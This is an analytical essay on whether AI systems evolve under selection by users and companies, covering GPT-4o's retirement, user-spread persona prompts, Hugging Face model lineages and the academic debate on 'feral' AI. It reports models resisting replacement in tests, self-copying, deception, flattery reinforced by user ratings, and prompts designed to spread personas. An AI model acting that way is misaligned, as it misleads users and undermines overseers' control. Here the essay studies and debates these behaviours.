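In the late 1990s, telecoms companies laid fibre-optic cable because they expected a large increase in internet traffic. Executives repeated a claim that traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. Odlyzko and Kerry Coffman found that it was actually doubling roughly once a year. Global Crossing, which had laid cables under the Atlantic and Pacific, went bankrupt in January 2002 with debts of $12.4 billion. A Singaporean company later took 61.5% of the business for $250 million. The cables stayed in use, and the new owner could charge less because it didn't have to recover the cost of laying them.

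Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, offer a simple model of how such booms overshoot. Supply x, demand y and investment z change over time like this:

dx/dt = bz − dx

dy/dt = ry(1 − y/u) − αxy

dz/dt = αxy − cz

Investment creates supply at a rate b, and supply wears out at a rate d. Demand recovers at a rate r towards a ceiling u, but falls as customers get what they want. Sales, αxy, attract new investment, which fades at a rate c. Because supply arrives after the investment, companies keep adding capacity after demand starts to fall.

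If every constant except b is set to 1, the market settles down when b is below about 5.4 and keeps swinging between boom and bust when b is higher. When Roman and Bertolotti connect several technologies that stimulate one another, the swings can become chaotic, and they warn that AI could go through another "winter" of low investment. The model assumes that customers who buy a product are satisfied for a while before they want another. That suits cars or game consoles better than AI, because a firm that has replaced its claims department with AI needs it every day. Such dependence would make demand steadier and a bust milder.

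Data centres also leave less behind than railways or cables. About 65% of Google's third-quarter investment in technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. That may be optimistic, since Amazon cut its estimate for some servers to five years in 2025, citing the pace of AI development. The other 35% of Google's investment went on data centres with expected lives of 7 to 40 years. The buildings and power connections are the lasting part, like a railway's tunnels and embankments.

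A chip may also be worth replacing while it still works. If new chips do three times as much with the same electricity, a company that is short of power loses money by keeping the old ones. After a crash, companies would have spare power and would probably use old chips for longer. Trained models would also remain usable, because their weights don't wear out and cost very little to copy. AI could therefore get much cheaper for a few years, as internet traffic did.

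But Victorian railway companies could run trains for decades on lines that ruined shareholders had paid for, while AI users would need somebody to buy new chips within several years. Users' willingness to pay enough to cover those replacements would be a much better test of dependence than any investment made during the boom.

### Dependence, profit or rivalry

Cloud companies have real customers. *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) reports strong growth in both companies' cloud businesses. But current sales are small compared with planned investment. Even if all of OpenAI's $50 billion in revenue came from customers who couldn't do without it, that would equal only about 7% of what the four largest spenders plan to invest this year. Adding other AI companies' revenue would raise the share considerably, but much of that revenue must come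 from customers who find AI useful but could leave.

Executives mostly justify spending on AI by what they expect to earn later. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, believes the company's cloud business could reach a trillion dollars in yearly revenue within five to ten years. Meta has told investors that its personal agent, Muse, takes a lot of computing power to run. The company expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, and profitable once sales are large enough.

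Rivalry makes them build even when they doubt those forecasts. In September 2025 Mark Zuckerberg said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that the risk of being too slow was higher. Suppose a company expects to waste $200 billion if it builds and AI disappoints, and to lose $1 trillion if it holds back and AI succeeds. It should build if it thinks the chance of success is better than one in six, so building can make sense even when the company thinks AI will probably disappoint.

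This kind of bet explains most of the current building better than dependence does. So far, those who have become dependent are mainly AI's suppliers and others who earn money from the building, such as chip makers with no other product of the same size, cloud companies with 30-year leases, and Loudoun County, which needs new servers to tax. They have strong reasons to keep the boom going, but most of them cannot pay for it themselves. If investors lost confidence, Loudoun could approve more data centres and still find nobody willing to build them.

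## Can users keep a particular model or persona in existence?

Some users care very much which model they use, whereas a county that taxes servers has no reason to care whose model runs on them. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025, thousands of people demanded the old one back. Their campaign is the best test so far of whether users' loyalty can keep a particular AI system in use after its developer has replaced it.

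### GPT-4o's withdrawal, return and retirement

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and made it the default in ChatGPT. The company removed GPT-4o, then 15 months old, for most users without warning. Some of them had built their work around the old model, and others regarded it as a friend. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, a Reddit post whose author credited GPT-4o with help through anxiety and depression got 10,000 upvotes. Three days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model would come back. He said it was a mistake to suddenly remove models that people depended on for their work.

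OpenAI brought GPT-4o back only for paying subscribers. Altman said the company would watch how much they used it before deciding how long to keep it, according to 量子位's Chinese news report *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). In late September, users noticed that ChatGPT was passing emotional conversations to a different model even when they had picked GPT-4o. OpenAI said this was a safety measure and continued the practice.

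On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that newer models offered the warmth and creative help its admirers had asked for.

The 0.1% figure probably understates how many people wanted the model. Free users couldn't select it, and according to one petition, ChatGPT kept switching subscribers to GPT-5, so they had to change back by hand. If one user in 20 paid for ChatGPT, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers.

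ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so even 0.1% of them is 700,000 people. At $20 a month each, they would bring in $14 million a month. OpenAI would lose this money only if they cancelled. If nine in ten complained but kept paying, it would lose $1.4 million a month, and it could use the freed chips for something else.

The campaign has continued, but its demands have shrunk. A petition to keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT had 23,930 signatures by 11 October 2026. Another, which asks OpenAI to release the model's weights for non-commercial research, had 472. In late February, two weeks after the retirement, about thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. In July, a coalition under an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish the weights, or at least promise not to delete them. QbitAI (量子位) reports that OpenAI has not responded.

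Developers can still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, the interface that lets other software use its models. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) listed the first version of GPT-4o among the models due to close that day, and Batista (2026) confirmed afterwards in *Fim de uma era* that OpenAI had shut down its older models. OpenAI will close the two remaining general versions on 14 January 2027, according to its schedule for developers. After that, some developers may be able to pay for computers that run a retired model just for them.

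### What the protesters said

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Huiqian Lai, 2026) studied the protests of August 2025 using the 1,482 English posts on X, from 381 accounts, that included the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August. Two researchers read all the posts independently and then agreed on ten themes. Each researcher marked every post for every theme, and their agreement was 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

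About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a friend, companion or source of comfort. About 13% described practical dependence. One person, for example, called the model a partner in a creative business and said its removal was a huge blow. About 6% of posts did both. Nearly 59% fitted none of the ten themes. Of the rest, about two-thirds expressed attachment and just under a third described practical dependence.

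These are people's own accounts of relying on the model, not measurements of dependence.

Lai also tested whether the lack of choice had contributed to the protest. Of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% also demanded rights or a say in the decision, compared with 15% of the 1,410 posts with little or no language of this kind. But 31 posts is a very small sample, and people who write about force are likely to write about rights anyway, because both are common in the language of protest.

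The accounts in the sample posted almost four times each on average, so the percentages describe posts, not people. Lai acknowledges that users who post under a protest hashtag may not resemble those who didn't post, and that people may exaggerate grief for an audience. The results also depend heavily on language and method. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which covers the first 48 hours, found attachment in 78% of Japanese posts but 38% of English ones, and even the English figure is well above Lai's.

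Some critics thought users' attachment to GPT-4o was itself the danger. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports the argument that the model pleased people so well that they resisted its retirement. If so, its traits helped keep it in service for a while, which is how indirect reproduction through affection would work. But people also protest when a company discontinues a much-loved car or changes a recipe, so the protests don't show that GPT-4o had unusual influence over its users.

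It isn't clear what users missed about the older models. Many called the newer ones cold, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested several generations of GPT models and did not find that empathy had declined. Users may have missed a familiar manner, which a test of empathy wouldn't measure.

### Moving a persona to another model

One protester wrote of a companion named Rui that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui". A user who thinks this way can only appeal to OpenAI, and Lai found few stories of people taking their companion elsewhere. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, however, some of its users tried to recreate their companions on other services, according to a study by Jaime Banks that Lai cites. A user can do this without the original model if they think of the companion as a character that text can describe.

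People can also revive a persona long after its developer has dropped it. Sydney was the code name of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, and the instructions that defined it leaked. For *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026), researchers had 12 language models write 4,536 fables. The models wrote some as themselves, some as Sydney under the leaked instructions, and the rest as Sydney based on what they had learned about it from their training data. Nobody needed Microsoft's permission to do this, though whether the result is Sydney or an impression of Sydney is partly a matter of definition.

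Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes how other users have spread personas to strangers, mostly on Reddit. Lopez set out to study psychosis linked to chatbots and looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts. Many belonged to people who weren't psychotic but had become absorbed in a chatbot persona focused on mysticism and spirals.

Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025. They multiplied at the start of April, shortly after OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 27 March, and the great majority began with that model. Typically, a user announced that a chatbot had "awakened" and then posted long statements in its voice. Many users later published what Lopez calls "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in other people's chats. Others wrote "spores", which record a particular persona so it can continue in a new chat or another company's model.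 Some users published manifestos partly so that future models would train on them.

The posts, their dates, and people's sharing of the prompts are all documented. Lopez also tried a few seeds informally and, by Lopez's own judgment, got the right kind of persona about half the time, even from GPT-5.

Lopez only infers that the personas promote interests of their own, that they persuade users to spread them, and that most of them harm their users by reinforcing false beliefs. Lopez found only a few transcripts of the private chats, so in most cases nobody can tell whether the user or the chatbot first suggested posting anything. Lopez also names heavy cannabis use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors, but did not compare these users with similar people who never met such a persona. A search of public posts also misses users who talk to the same kind of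 persona but never post about it.

It is also hard to tell whether the manifestos have influenced later models. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) gives an example of how little text might be needed to influence a model. In 2024 academics invented an eye condition and posted two obviously bogus papers about it, and chatbots later told users the condition was real. But a chatbot that searches the web could have found the papers without having been trained on them.

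### The text as a parasite

Lopez compares the personas to parasites, and *Persona Parasitology* (2026) works out what the comparison would predict. It treats a pattern of text as what reproduces, passing through people and models much as a virus passes through cells, and the persona as only a symptom. A persona could therefore be kind, or even sincere, while the text behind it spreads in a way that harms people.

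In biology, how much a parasite harms its host depends partly on how it spreads. A parasite that needs a living, active host for a long time does better if it is mild. By analogy, a text that survives through a long private relationship should be fairly harmless, because the user has to be well enough to keep coming back. One that spreads through public posts can do more damage. A text that reaches future models through their training data depends on a user only until it is uploaded. If chatbots pass a text directly to each other, its spread does not favour keeping people well.

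*Persona Parasitology* therefore predicts that the texts will split into distinct strains, some suited to private companionship and others to rapid spread on a particular site. Features that help a text spread, such as a persona's stated wish to continue existing, should last, while decorative ones, such as spirals, should change over time. If developers start filtering these texts out, versions that evade the filters should appear within months. A more tentative prediction is that cases will become either very mild or very harmful, with fewer in between.

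The essay also proposes a test. If the personas still looked alike in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection. The limited evidence so far suggests they do. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, from August 2026, describes the imagery in these communities as converging, with the spiral at the centre. But it cites Lopez for the spiral, so it may partly describe the same posts from 2025. The personas may also look alike because too few people passed the texts on for distinct strains to form, a possibility the essay acknowledges.

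Developers can also change the host in a way that has no close parallel in biology. Suppose each posting of a seed leads on average to 1.2 further postings, so that a hundred postings lead to about 250 in the fifth round. If a new model responds to the seed half as often, each posting leads to only 0.6 more, and the fifth round has about eight. Retiring GPT-4o could therefore stop a persona from spreading even though other models can still produce it.

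People also have their own reasons for posting these texts. A lonely user may want to save a companion, a believer may want converts, and someone else may enjoy the attention. nyxwrites' *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026) says the user and the persona together produce a story that flatters both. It also points out that the personas could resemble each other without any copying, because their underlying models learned from largely the same text. A commenter on *Persona Parasitology* suggests that a model trained to hold people's attention would learn to produce vague spiritual talk for those who like it.

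These explanations weaken the claim that the personas are recruiting people, but they don't rule out selection among the texts, because people will repost a moving prompt more than a dull one, whatever their reasons. Lopez documents some copying of openly shared seeds but does not count which versions people copied most, so there is no measurement of selection.

Human motives can't account for everything. In the experiments for *Mind Viruses* (2026), researchers evolved messages that spread among AI agents, and themes such as resonance and persistence kept recurring even without lonely users reposting the messages. The models' shared training data could still explain the themes.

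### A bankrupt company's characters

Character.AI runs a site where people talk to thousands of AI characters, often as friends or romantic partners. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). In early December it announced a buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which bid over $32 million for the brand, the apps and the AI models (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). Under the planned sale, the site would keep running, and adult users would keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. A court still has to approve the sale, with a hearing set for 7 and 8 December.

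The buyer, backed by the investment firm Octave Advisors, is paying largely for a site that people already visit, so users didn't have to campaign for the bid. Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that state attorneys general counted more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. The bid comes to about $1.70 for each of the other roughly 19 million, and less counting users abroad. Such a low price suggests that the buyer doesn't expect to earn much from most users, however fond they are of their characters.

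Forty-two attorneys general tried to block the sale of Character.AI over children's privacy. The buyer will not receive the accounts of anyone under 18, so those users will lose their characters, however attached they are to them. The promise made to adult users covers their characters but not the model that runs them. If the new owner switches to a cheaper model, the characters will survive, but Character.AI's own line of models may end.

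### How developers retire models

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three for specialised versions, unless safety or legal compliance requires less. It gave three months' notice for the last general versions of GPT-4o. Anthropic promises 60 days, and its *Model deprecations* list shows that it gave little more than that for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it retired on 30 November 2026. Both policies give customers time to move their work but no way to stop a retirement.

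In November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews models before retiring them and records any preferences they express. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote at the time, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs.

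Users' attachment was one of Anthropic's four reasons. The others were research, the possibility that models have interests that matter morally, and safety, since some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. Anthropic says it can't keep every model available because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. Storing a model's weights is cheap by comparison, but users can't talk to a model that is only stored.

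Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but made an exception by keeping it available to all paying users of its Claude app, partly because so many people loved it (*An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*). It has made no such promise for other models. Claude 3 Sonnet is still retired, although about 200 people held a funeral for the Claude 3 family in San Francisco in August 2025, where one mourner described Sonnet's influence in a eulogy.

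xAI has published the weights of some older Grok models. A petition for GPT-4o, *Open Source GPT-4o*, cites the release of Grok-1 in March 2024 and Grok-2.5 in August 2025 as precedents. Its supporters aren't waiting for OpenAI, and have announced guides to imitating GPT-4o on models that anyone can download.

### What loyalty has achieved

The protests of August 2025 won GPT-4o another six months in ChatGPT. It stayed available longer in the API, but that is weaker evidence of user loyalty, because OpenAI routinely gives businesses time to rewrite their software. OpenAI says the protesters' feedback also directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so some of what people liked about the old model may remain in the newer ones. But OpenAI decided which traits to keep, and it had been trying to get rid of GPT-4o's habit of flattering people, which some users may have liked just as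 much.

GPT-4o's loyal users have not obtained its weights, a promise to preserve them, or any say over when OpenAI retires a model. Even Claude Opus 3's users have access only for as long as Anthropic chooses to provide it.

Users can keep a model in existence much more easily once its developer has published the weights, because the developer can't take them back. They still need somewhere to run the model. Grok-1 has 314 billion parameters, which take up about 630 gigabytes at two bytes each, far more than a home computer can hold in memory. A group of admirers would have to pay every month to rent a server with several large AI chips.

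## Does selection by users and companies make AI evolve?

For AI to evolve through indirect reproduction, many people's choices must together give later models more of the traits that made people choose earlier ones. Admirers who pay to keep one old model running don't have this effect, because they don't change what other models are like. Evolution requires Lewontin's three conditions: variation, differential reproduction and inheritance.

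Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that AI will meet all three conditions for natural selection. Companies, armies and private users want different things from AI, so they will use different systems, and people will copy or imitate some of these more than others. He considers the inheritance condition easy to meet because any resemblance between one version and the next is enough. Even a model trained from scratch inherits something if its developer reuses a design or training data that worked before.

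This standard is easy to meet, and Hendrycks thinks web browsers meet it too. Microsoft made Internet Explorer necessary for some websites and prevented users from removing it, but people still left for better browsers. Microsoft still has a browser, but Internet Explorer's replacement, Edge, uses the underlying technology of a competitor, Google's Chrome. Lock-in therefore didn't preserve Internet Explorer's traits.

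### Family trees on Hugging Face

The best evidence of inheritance comes from *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), which uses the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face to trace which ones people made from existing models. Someone might train an existing model further, for example, or compress it to run on a smaller computer. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 18 direct descendants, and only two of them had descendants of their own, yet the whole family came to 147 models over five generations. Selection requires this kind of uneven reproduction, but luck or publicity could also explain the unevenness.

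The researchers treated each model's public record, which lists details such as its licence, languages and task, as its DNA. Models from the same family had more similar records than models paired at random, as expected if models inherit traits. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. If the changes were random copying errors, each sibling would resemble the parent more, because it would differ from the parent only by its own errors but from its sibling by both sets. The siblings must therefore have changed in similar ways.

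Licences changed in 15% of 320,065 parent–child pairs, usually away from the restrictive licences that companies write for their own models. When the researchers put the 20 most common licences in a single order, 132 of the 140 trends from one licence to another followed that order. The listed task changed in 23% of pairs. Descendants had fewer languages listed and drifted strongly towards English, and their documentation was about half as long as their parents'.

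These labels are weak evidence about behaviour, because a person can change a model's licence without changing its weights. Siblings may also look alike because the same software filled in their records. About 30% of derived models have documentation with a phrase such as "automatically generated".

### Selection or redesign?

The drift on Hugging Face also doesn't establish that selection was at work. The Price equation, a general formula for evolutionary change that Hendrycks relies on, helps to explain why:

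Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

Here z is how much of a trait a model has, w is its number of descendants, and Δz is the average difference in the trait between those descendants and their parent. A bar marks an average over all the parents. The covariance term measures selection, and is positive when models with more of the trait have more descendants. The other term measures change between parents and their descendants, which in AI comes mostly from redesign.

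Suppose 50 of 100 models flatter their users. Each flatterer has three descendants, and each of the others has one. If every descendant inherits its parent's behavior, the next generation has 150 flatterers and 50 others, so selection raises the share of flatterers from 50% to 75%. But if developers redesign a third of the flatterers' descendants to remove the habit, only 100 of the 200 models flatter users, and the share stays at 50%.

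The Hugging Face study found its trends by comparing parent models with the models derived from them, so it measured redesign rather than selection. It would have found the same drift towards English if every model had the same number of descendants. Laufer and colleagues suggest that the drift reflects a strong market for English-language products. They may be right, but evidence of selection would be English-only models having more descendants than other models.

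### Why competition might favour selfish AI

Hendrycks argues that AI evolves and that competition between companies and between countries will weaken human control over which systems spread. He also argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and he concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second company's agent has more options, so Hendrycks expects it to generally do better. He thinks that if some developers build considerate AI, others will build less considerate AI that outcompetes it.

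Hendrycks also expects some systems to become part of power grids, financial systems and people's private lives, which would make them hard to switch off. Being useful, or only appearing useful, would help a system spread.

The advantage of breaking the law depends on how likely the authorities are to catch it and how large the fine is. If an illegal shortcut earns $1 million and the authorities catch one case in ten, a fine of more than $10 million makes the lawbreaking agent the worse choice.

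Hendrycks's definition of selfishness is also very broad. He says an AI that automates a task and leaves somebody jobless is often behaving selfishly, a standard that would also apply to the power loom. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also counts AI as selfish if it helps people develop more intelligent but less understandable AI. Markets may well favour selfishness in this sense, but it doesn't follow that they favour systems that resist shutdown.

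### Domesticated AI

Dogs evolved under selection too, but many breeders wanted obedience. People killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, so docility spread. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich use this example against Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?*. They accept that AI can meet Lewontin's conditions, but argue that we can't tell from those conditions alone which traits will spread.

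They borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space". Each dimension of the space is a way in which a population can be more or less like the textbook cases of natural selection. Applied to AI, some of the dimensions look roughly like this:

| Dimension | Textbook natural selection | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Accurate, with occasional errors | Exact, or with planned changes |
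| Size of changes | Mostly small | Small adjustments or complete redesigns |
| Source of traits | A few parents | Parents, competitors and shared research |
| Reasons for success | The individual's own traits | Its traits, but also its price and marketing |
| Who decides what reproduces | Nobody | Developers and customers |

Boudry and Friederich think borrowing between lineages weakens natural selection. On Hugging Face, models merged from two or more parents are much rarer than models with one parent, so lineages there mix less than Boudry and Friederich might expect. But the family trees of these models leave out ideas and training methods that developers borrow without recording it.

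For Boudry and Friederich, the most important difference is that people deliberately choose which AI systems to develop and release, so they call AI domesticated. GPT-5, for example, didn't arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. Domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since people have bred dogs to fight and an army could select AI for killing. The two philosophers use the term "going feral" for AI systems beginning to reproduce without human supervision, and they agree with Hendrycks that the danger would then be grave.

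They also deny that competition has to make a technology more dangerous. Airlines compete, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers care about safety and governments regulate it. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing in 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy.

Aviation is a poor guide to harmful traits that customers like, though. Passengers don't want plane crashes, but the users whom Sharma and colleagues studied tended to approve of potentially disempowering conversations, so a company could select for them without wanting to. Darwin called this unconscious selection. People keep the animals they like best, and over time they change the breed without having planned to. Most selection by AI's users must work this way, because people choosing a chatbot rarely think about how their choice will affect later models.

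### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI*, which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, makes a similar distinction. Its abstract, which The Living Library reproduces, contrasts human-controlled "breeder" conditions with "ecosystem" conditions, in which selection comes from an open environment and human control erodes.

Tierra is an ecosystem of small programs that copy themselves and compete for a computer's memory and processing time. Parasitic programs evolved there, followed by parasites of those parasites. The Darwin Gödel Machine is harder to classify. It picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version and tests the result. Müller and colleagues think methods like this are moving towards an ecosystem. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that people chose the coding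 tests that largely determine which agents have descendants.

Indirect reproduction mostly happens under breeder conditions, since people request the copies. When users spread personas, the conditions are closer to an ecosystem, because no person or company controls who copies a prompt.

Müller and colleagues still think the comparison with domestication is too reassuring, partly because nobody is in overall charge of breeding AI. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, hobbyists and competitors can copy and change it cheaply. The Hugging Face data support them on this. Google's licence for its Gemma models requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include the same agreement, but people who change the licence most often choose one without that condition, so Google has evidently not enforced the requirement.

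Boudry answers that domestication has usually happened without a central plan, as when thousands of people shaped medieval crops and dogs. He adds that breeders with different tastes select for different traits, which makes it less likely that a single selfish type of AI will take over. This holds only as long as their tastes differ. If nearly everybody likes praise, independent breeders will still select for flattery.

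Müller and colleagues also point out that later users can undo a developer's selection for docility. A platform may prefer the models that best hold people's attention, and criminals may prefer those that are best at attacks. Boudry accepts this and compares it to tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be as addictive as possible, but he attributes such harm to human intentions rather than blind evolution. That distinction matters much more to regulators, who can forbid a company to design an addictive product, than to the person who is addicted.

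Their other objection is that the trait AI developers most want, cognitive ability, is what lets people control other species. Cattle breeders selected for milk, and giving more milk doesn't help cows escape. Boudry replies that chess programs now far outplay every grandmaster but are no harder to control. But a chess program can only play chess, whereas a model that gets better at writing code and finding security flaws is improving at the skills it would need to escape.

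Boudry's argument is stronger when he says that ability alone doesn't create a drive to escape or dominate. An organism can do harm without intelligence or a conscious wish. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of rabies, a simple virus that manipulates the mammals it infects. But the virus evolved this ability through a long history of blind selection, which current AI models haven't had.

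### Sugar beet and cannabis

Müller and colleagues ask who controlled whom when people bred sugar beet for more sugar, or cannabis for more THC, the substance that makes users high. Boudry thinks this framing is misleading. One could equally say that poodles' genes manipulate people by making poodles fluffy, but people's liking for fluffy dogs already explains the breed.

He is right about sugar beet. People liked sweet things long before anyone bred sugar beet, so the plant didn't create the taste it was bred to satisfy. Cannabis is different, at least for some users. Regular use builds up tolerance, so a heavy user needs more THC for the same effect and has a reason to buy a stronger plant. The growers still choose the seed, and the plant doesn't control them. But an explanation that starts with the buyers' preferences leaves out how the plant helped form those preferences.

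AI could resemble either plant. A flattering model appeals to people's existing liking for praise, much as sugar beet appeals to a sweet tooth. A model that has replaced a firm's claims department changes what the firm wants, because any successor must fit the procedures the firm built around the old model. Dependence can therefore influence both how much AI people build and which traits it inherits.

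### The exchange in PNAS

Boudry made his case in Quillette in May 2026, and PNAS published a condensed version as a commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*. He agreed that uncontrolled AI evolution would be a serious threat but thought Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had overstated how close it was.

In their 2 July reply, Müller and colleagues argued that when some experts think society could collapse, the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion. Boudry objected in *What Does AI Want?* that such caution has downsides too. For example, he blames opposition to nuclear energy for tens of thousands of premature deaths from fossil fuel air pollution.

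In their reply, Müller and colleagues expect that developers will have to judge increasingly complex AI by its outward behaviour, which makes rare failures hard to find. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in a million conversations. A developer that runs 100,000 test conversations has only about a 10% chance of seeing it. If the model then had 100 million conversations a day, the failure would happen about 100 times a day.

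Boudry answered that breeders judged dogs by their outward traits for thousands of years without knowing genetics. But a breeder's mistake affected one litter at a time, while a developer can release a faulty model to everybody on the same day.

Müller and colleagues also disagree with Boudry about deception. They argue that a deceptive AI could gain leverage over people, which could help it start reproducing by itself. They cite experiments in which models copied themselves without explicit instructions. Boudry replies that a deployed language model gains nothing from deceiving anyone, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether the deception succeeds.

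Developers can train new models on users' ratings, and OpenAI cited low usage when it retired GPT-4o. A model that only appeared helpful could therefore have more descendants than an honest one, without any motive of its own. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* sets a fair test, which is whether deceptive systems outcompete honest ones over many generations and pass the trait on. He thinks developers currently prevent this by retraining models that behave deceptively. Neither side of this debate has offered measurements that would settle it.

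Boudry supports his opponents' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI, but such a ban would have little effect on indirect reproduction. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add that regulators will struggle to use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone defines it with measurable thresholds.

### Could a person and an AI evolve as one unit?

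In PNAS in September 2025, Rainey and Hochberg asked whether selection could come to act on people and AI together. They open the article by imagining a worldwide AI system that learns from people and shapes them in return, but doesn't replicate (reprinted in Bownds, 2025, *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*). They suggest that humans could become parts of an entity that AI coordinates, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025).

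For a person and an AI to count as one evolving unit, Lewontin's conditions would have to hold for the pair, which would therefore need offspring of its own. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey describes three routes by which people and AI might approach this:

- **Lasting AI:** AI systems persist without reproducing, and change the conditions under which people evolve.
- **Replicating AI:** AI systems have their own lines of descent and form partnerships with people, as separate species do in symbiosis.
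- **Inherited AI:** each child receives an AI system derived from the one its parents used, so the pairing itself passes down the generations.

Rainey thinks today's language models are broadly lasting AI. Lasting AI doesn't produce a new evolving unit because the human-AI pair has no offspring. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology notes that AI already influences whom people choose as partners, but a couple who met through a dating app don't pass its algorithm on to their children.

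Even if parents did hand down their AI, models are replaced too quickly for much of it to survive. GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT for about 21 months. At that rate, a human generation of 25 years would span about 14 models. A child might inherit an account and its stored conversations, but would be very unlikely to inherit the AI their parents had used.

The daughter firms that Rainey imagines, each with a copy of its parent's AI, could reach that point faster. He expects these firms would tend to keep employees who complied with the AI's routines and decisions.

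He warns that if people and AI combined into one unit, people might not end up in charge. When two microbes fused into the complex cell, one gave rise to the nucleus and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Hochberg is calmer, and points out that in many such transitions the parts lost their autonomy but formed more complex and stable forms of life.

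The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that Rainey describes conditions without predicting that people and AI will meet them. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) asks what else a combined unit would need to count as a single thinking individual.

### What selection by demand would look like

If users' choices shape AI, the traits that spread would likely depend on who is choosing and what they notice. Consumer chatbots would likely become more flattering and better at keeping people talking. Models sold for programming would likely face less pressure to develop these traits, because their users can check whether the code runs.

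In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and the model began to praise almost anything its users wrote. The company withdrew the update within days. It later said that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, which had probably weakened its safeguards against flattery, and that users in its trials had seemed to like the new version. Selection by users' approval increased the flattery and the developer removed it, as in the example of the 100 models. This flattery became obvious very quickly, but a developer might not notice a slight increase with each new model, or might not want to give up the extra use that came with it.

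Companies are likely to favour models that fit easily into the software they already have. Many AI suppliers now accept requests in the format that OpenAI introduced, so a customer with a simple application can switch suppliers by changing a few lines of code. Selection by buyers therefore makes AI easier to adopt, but it also makes each supplier easier to leave. This gives suppliers a reason to add stored memories and special tools that customers would lose by switching.

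To test for selection, researchers could take many models descended from the same parent, with similar abilities and prices, and measure how much each one flatters its users. They would then count each model's users and descendants and test the descendants for flattery. If demand selects for flattery, the more flattering models should have more descendants, and those descendants should also flatter more than average. If all the models become more flattering at the same rate, regardless of popularity, a shared training method is a better explanation.

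Which traits selection favours could depend on whether researchers look within a firm or across the market. A manager might keep the AI agent that writes the most cheerful reports, while the firm loses customers to a competitor whose agent admits its mistakes. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) uses a version of the Price equation to separate competition among the AI agents inside firms from competition between the firms.

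Dependence would be influencing which traits survive if, after a cheaper and better competitor appeared, customers who had kept their alternatives switched to it while those who had lost them kept buying successors of the old model. This would be better evidence than a clear preference for flattering models, which could have other causes.

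## Would AI that needs people go on benefiting them?

AI systems also depend on people to make chips, run power stations and repair what breaks. Samuel Butler thought machines would "treat us kindly" because they needed us. In November 2026 Lo and Zhao tested this idea with a mathematical model. They found that even when AI needs people, selection favours AI that helps people only if people support helpful AI more than other AI.

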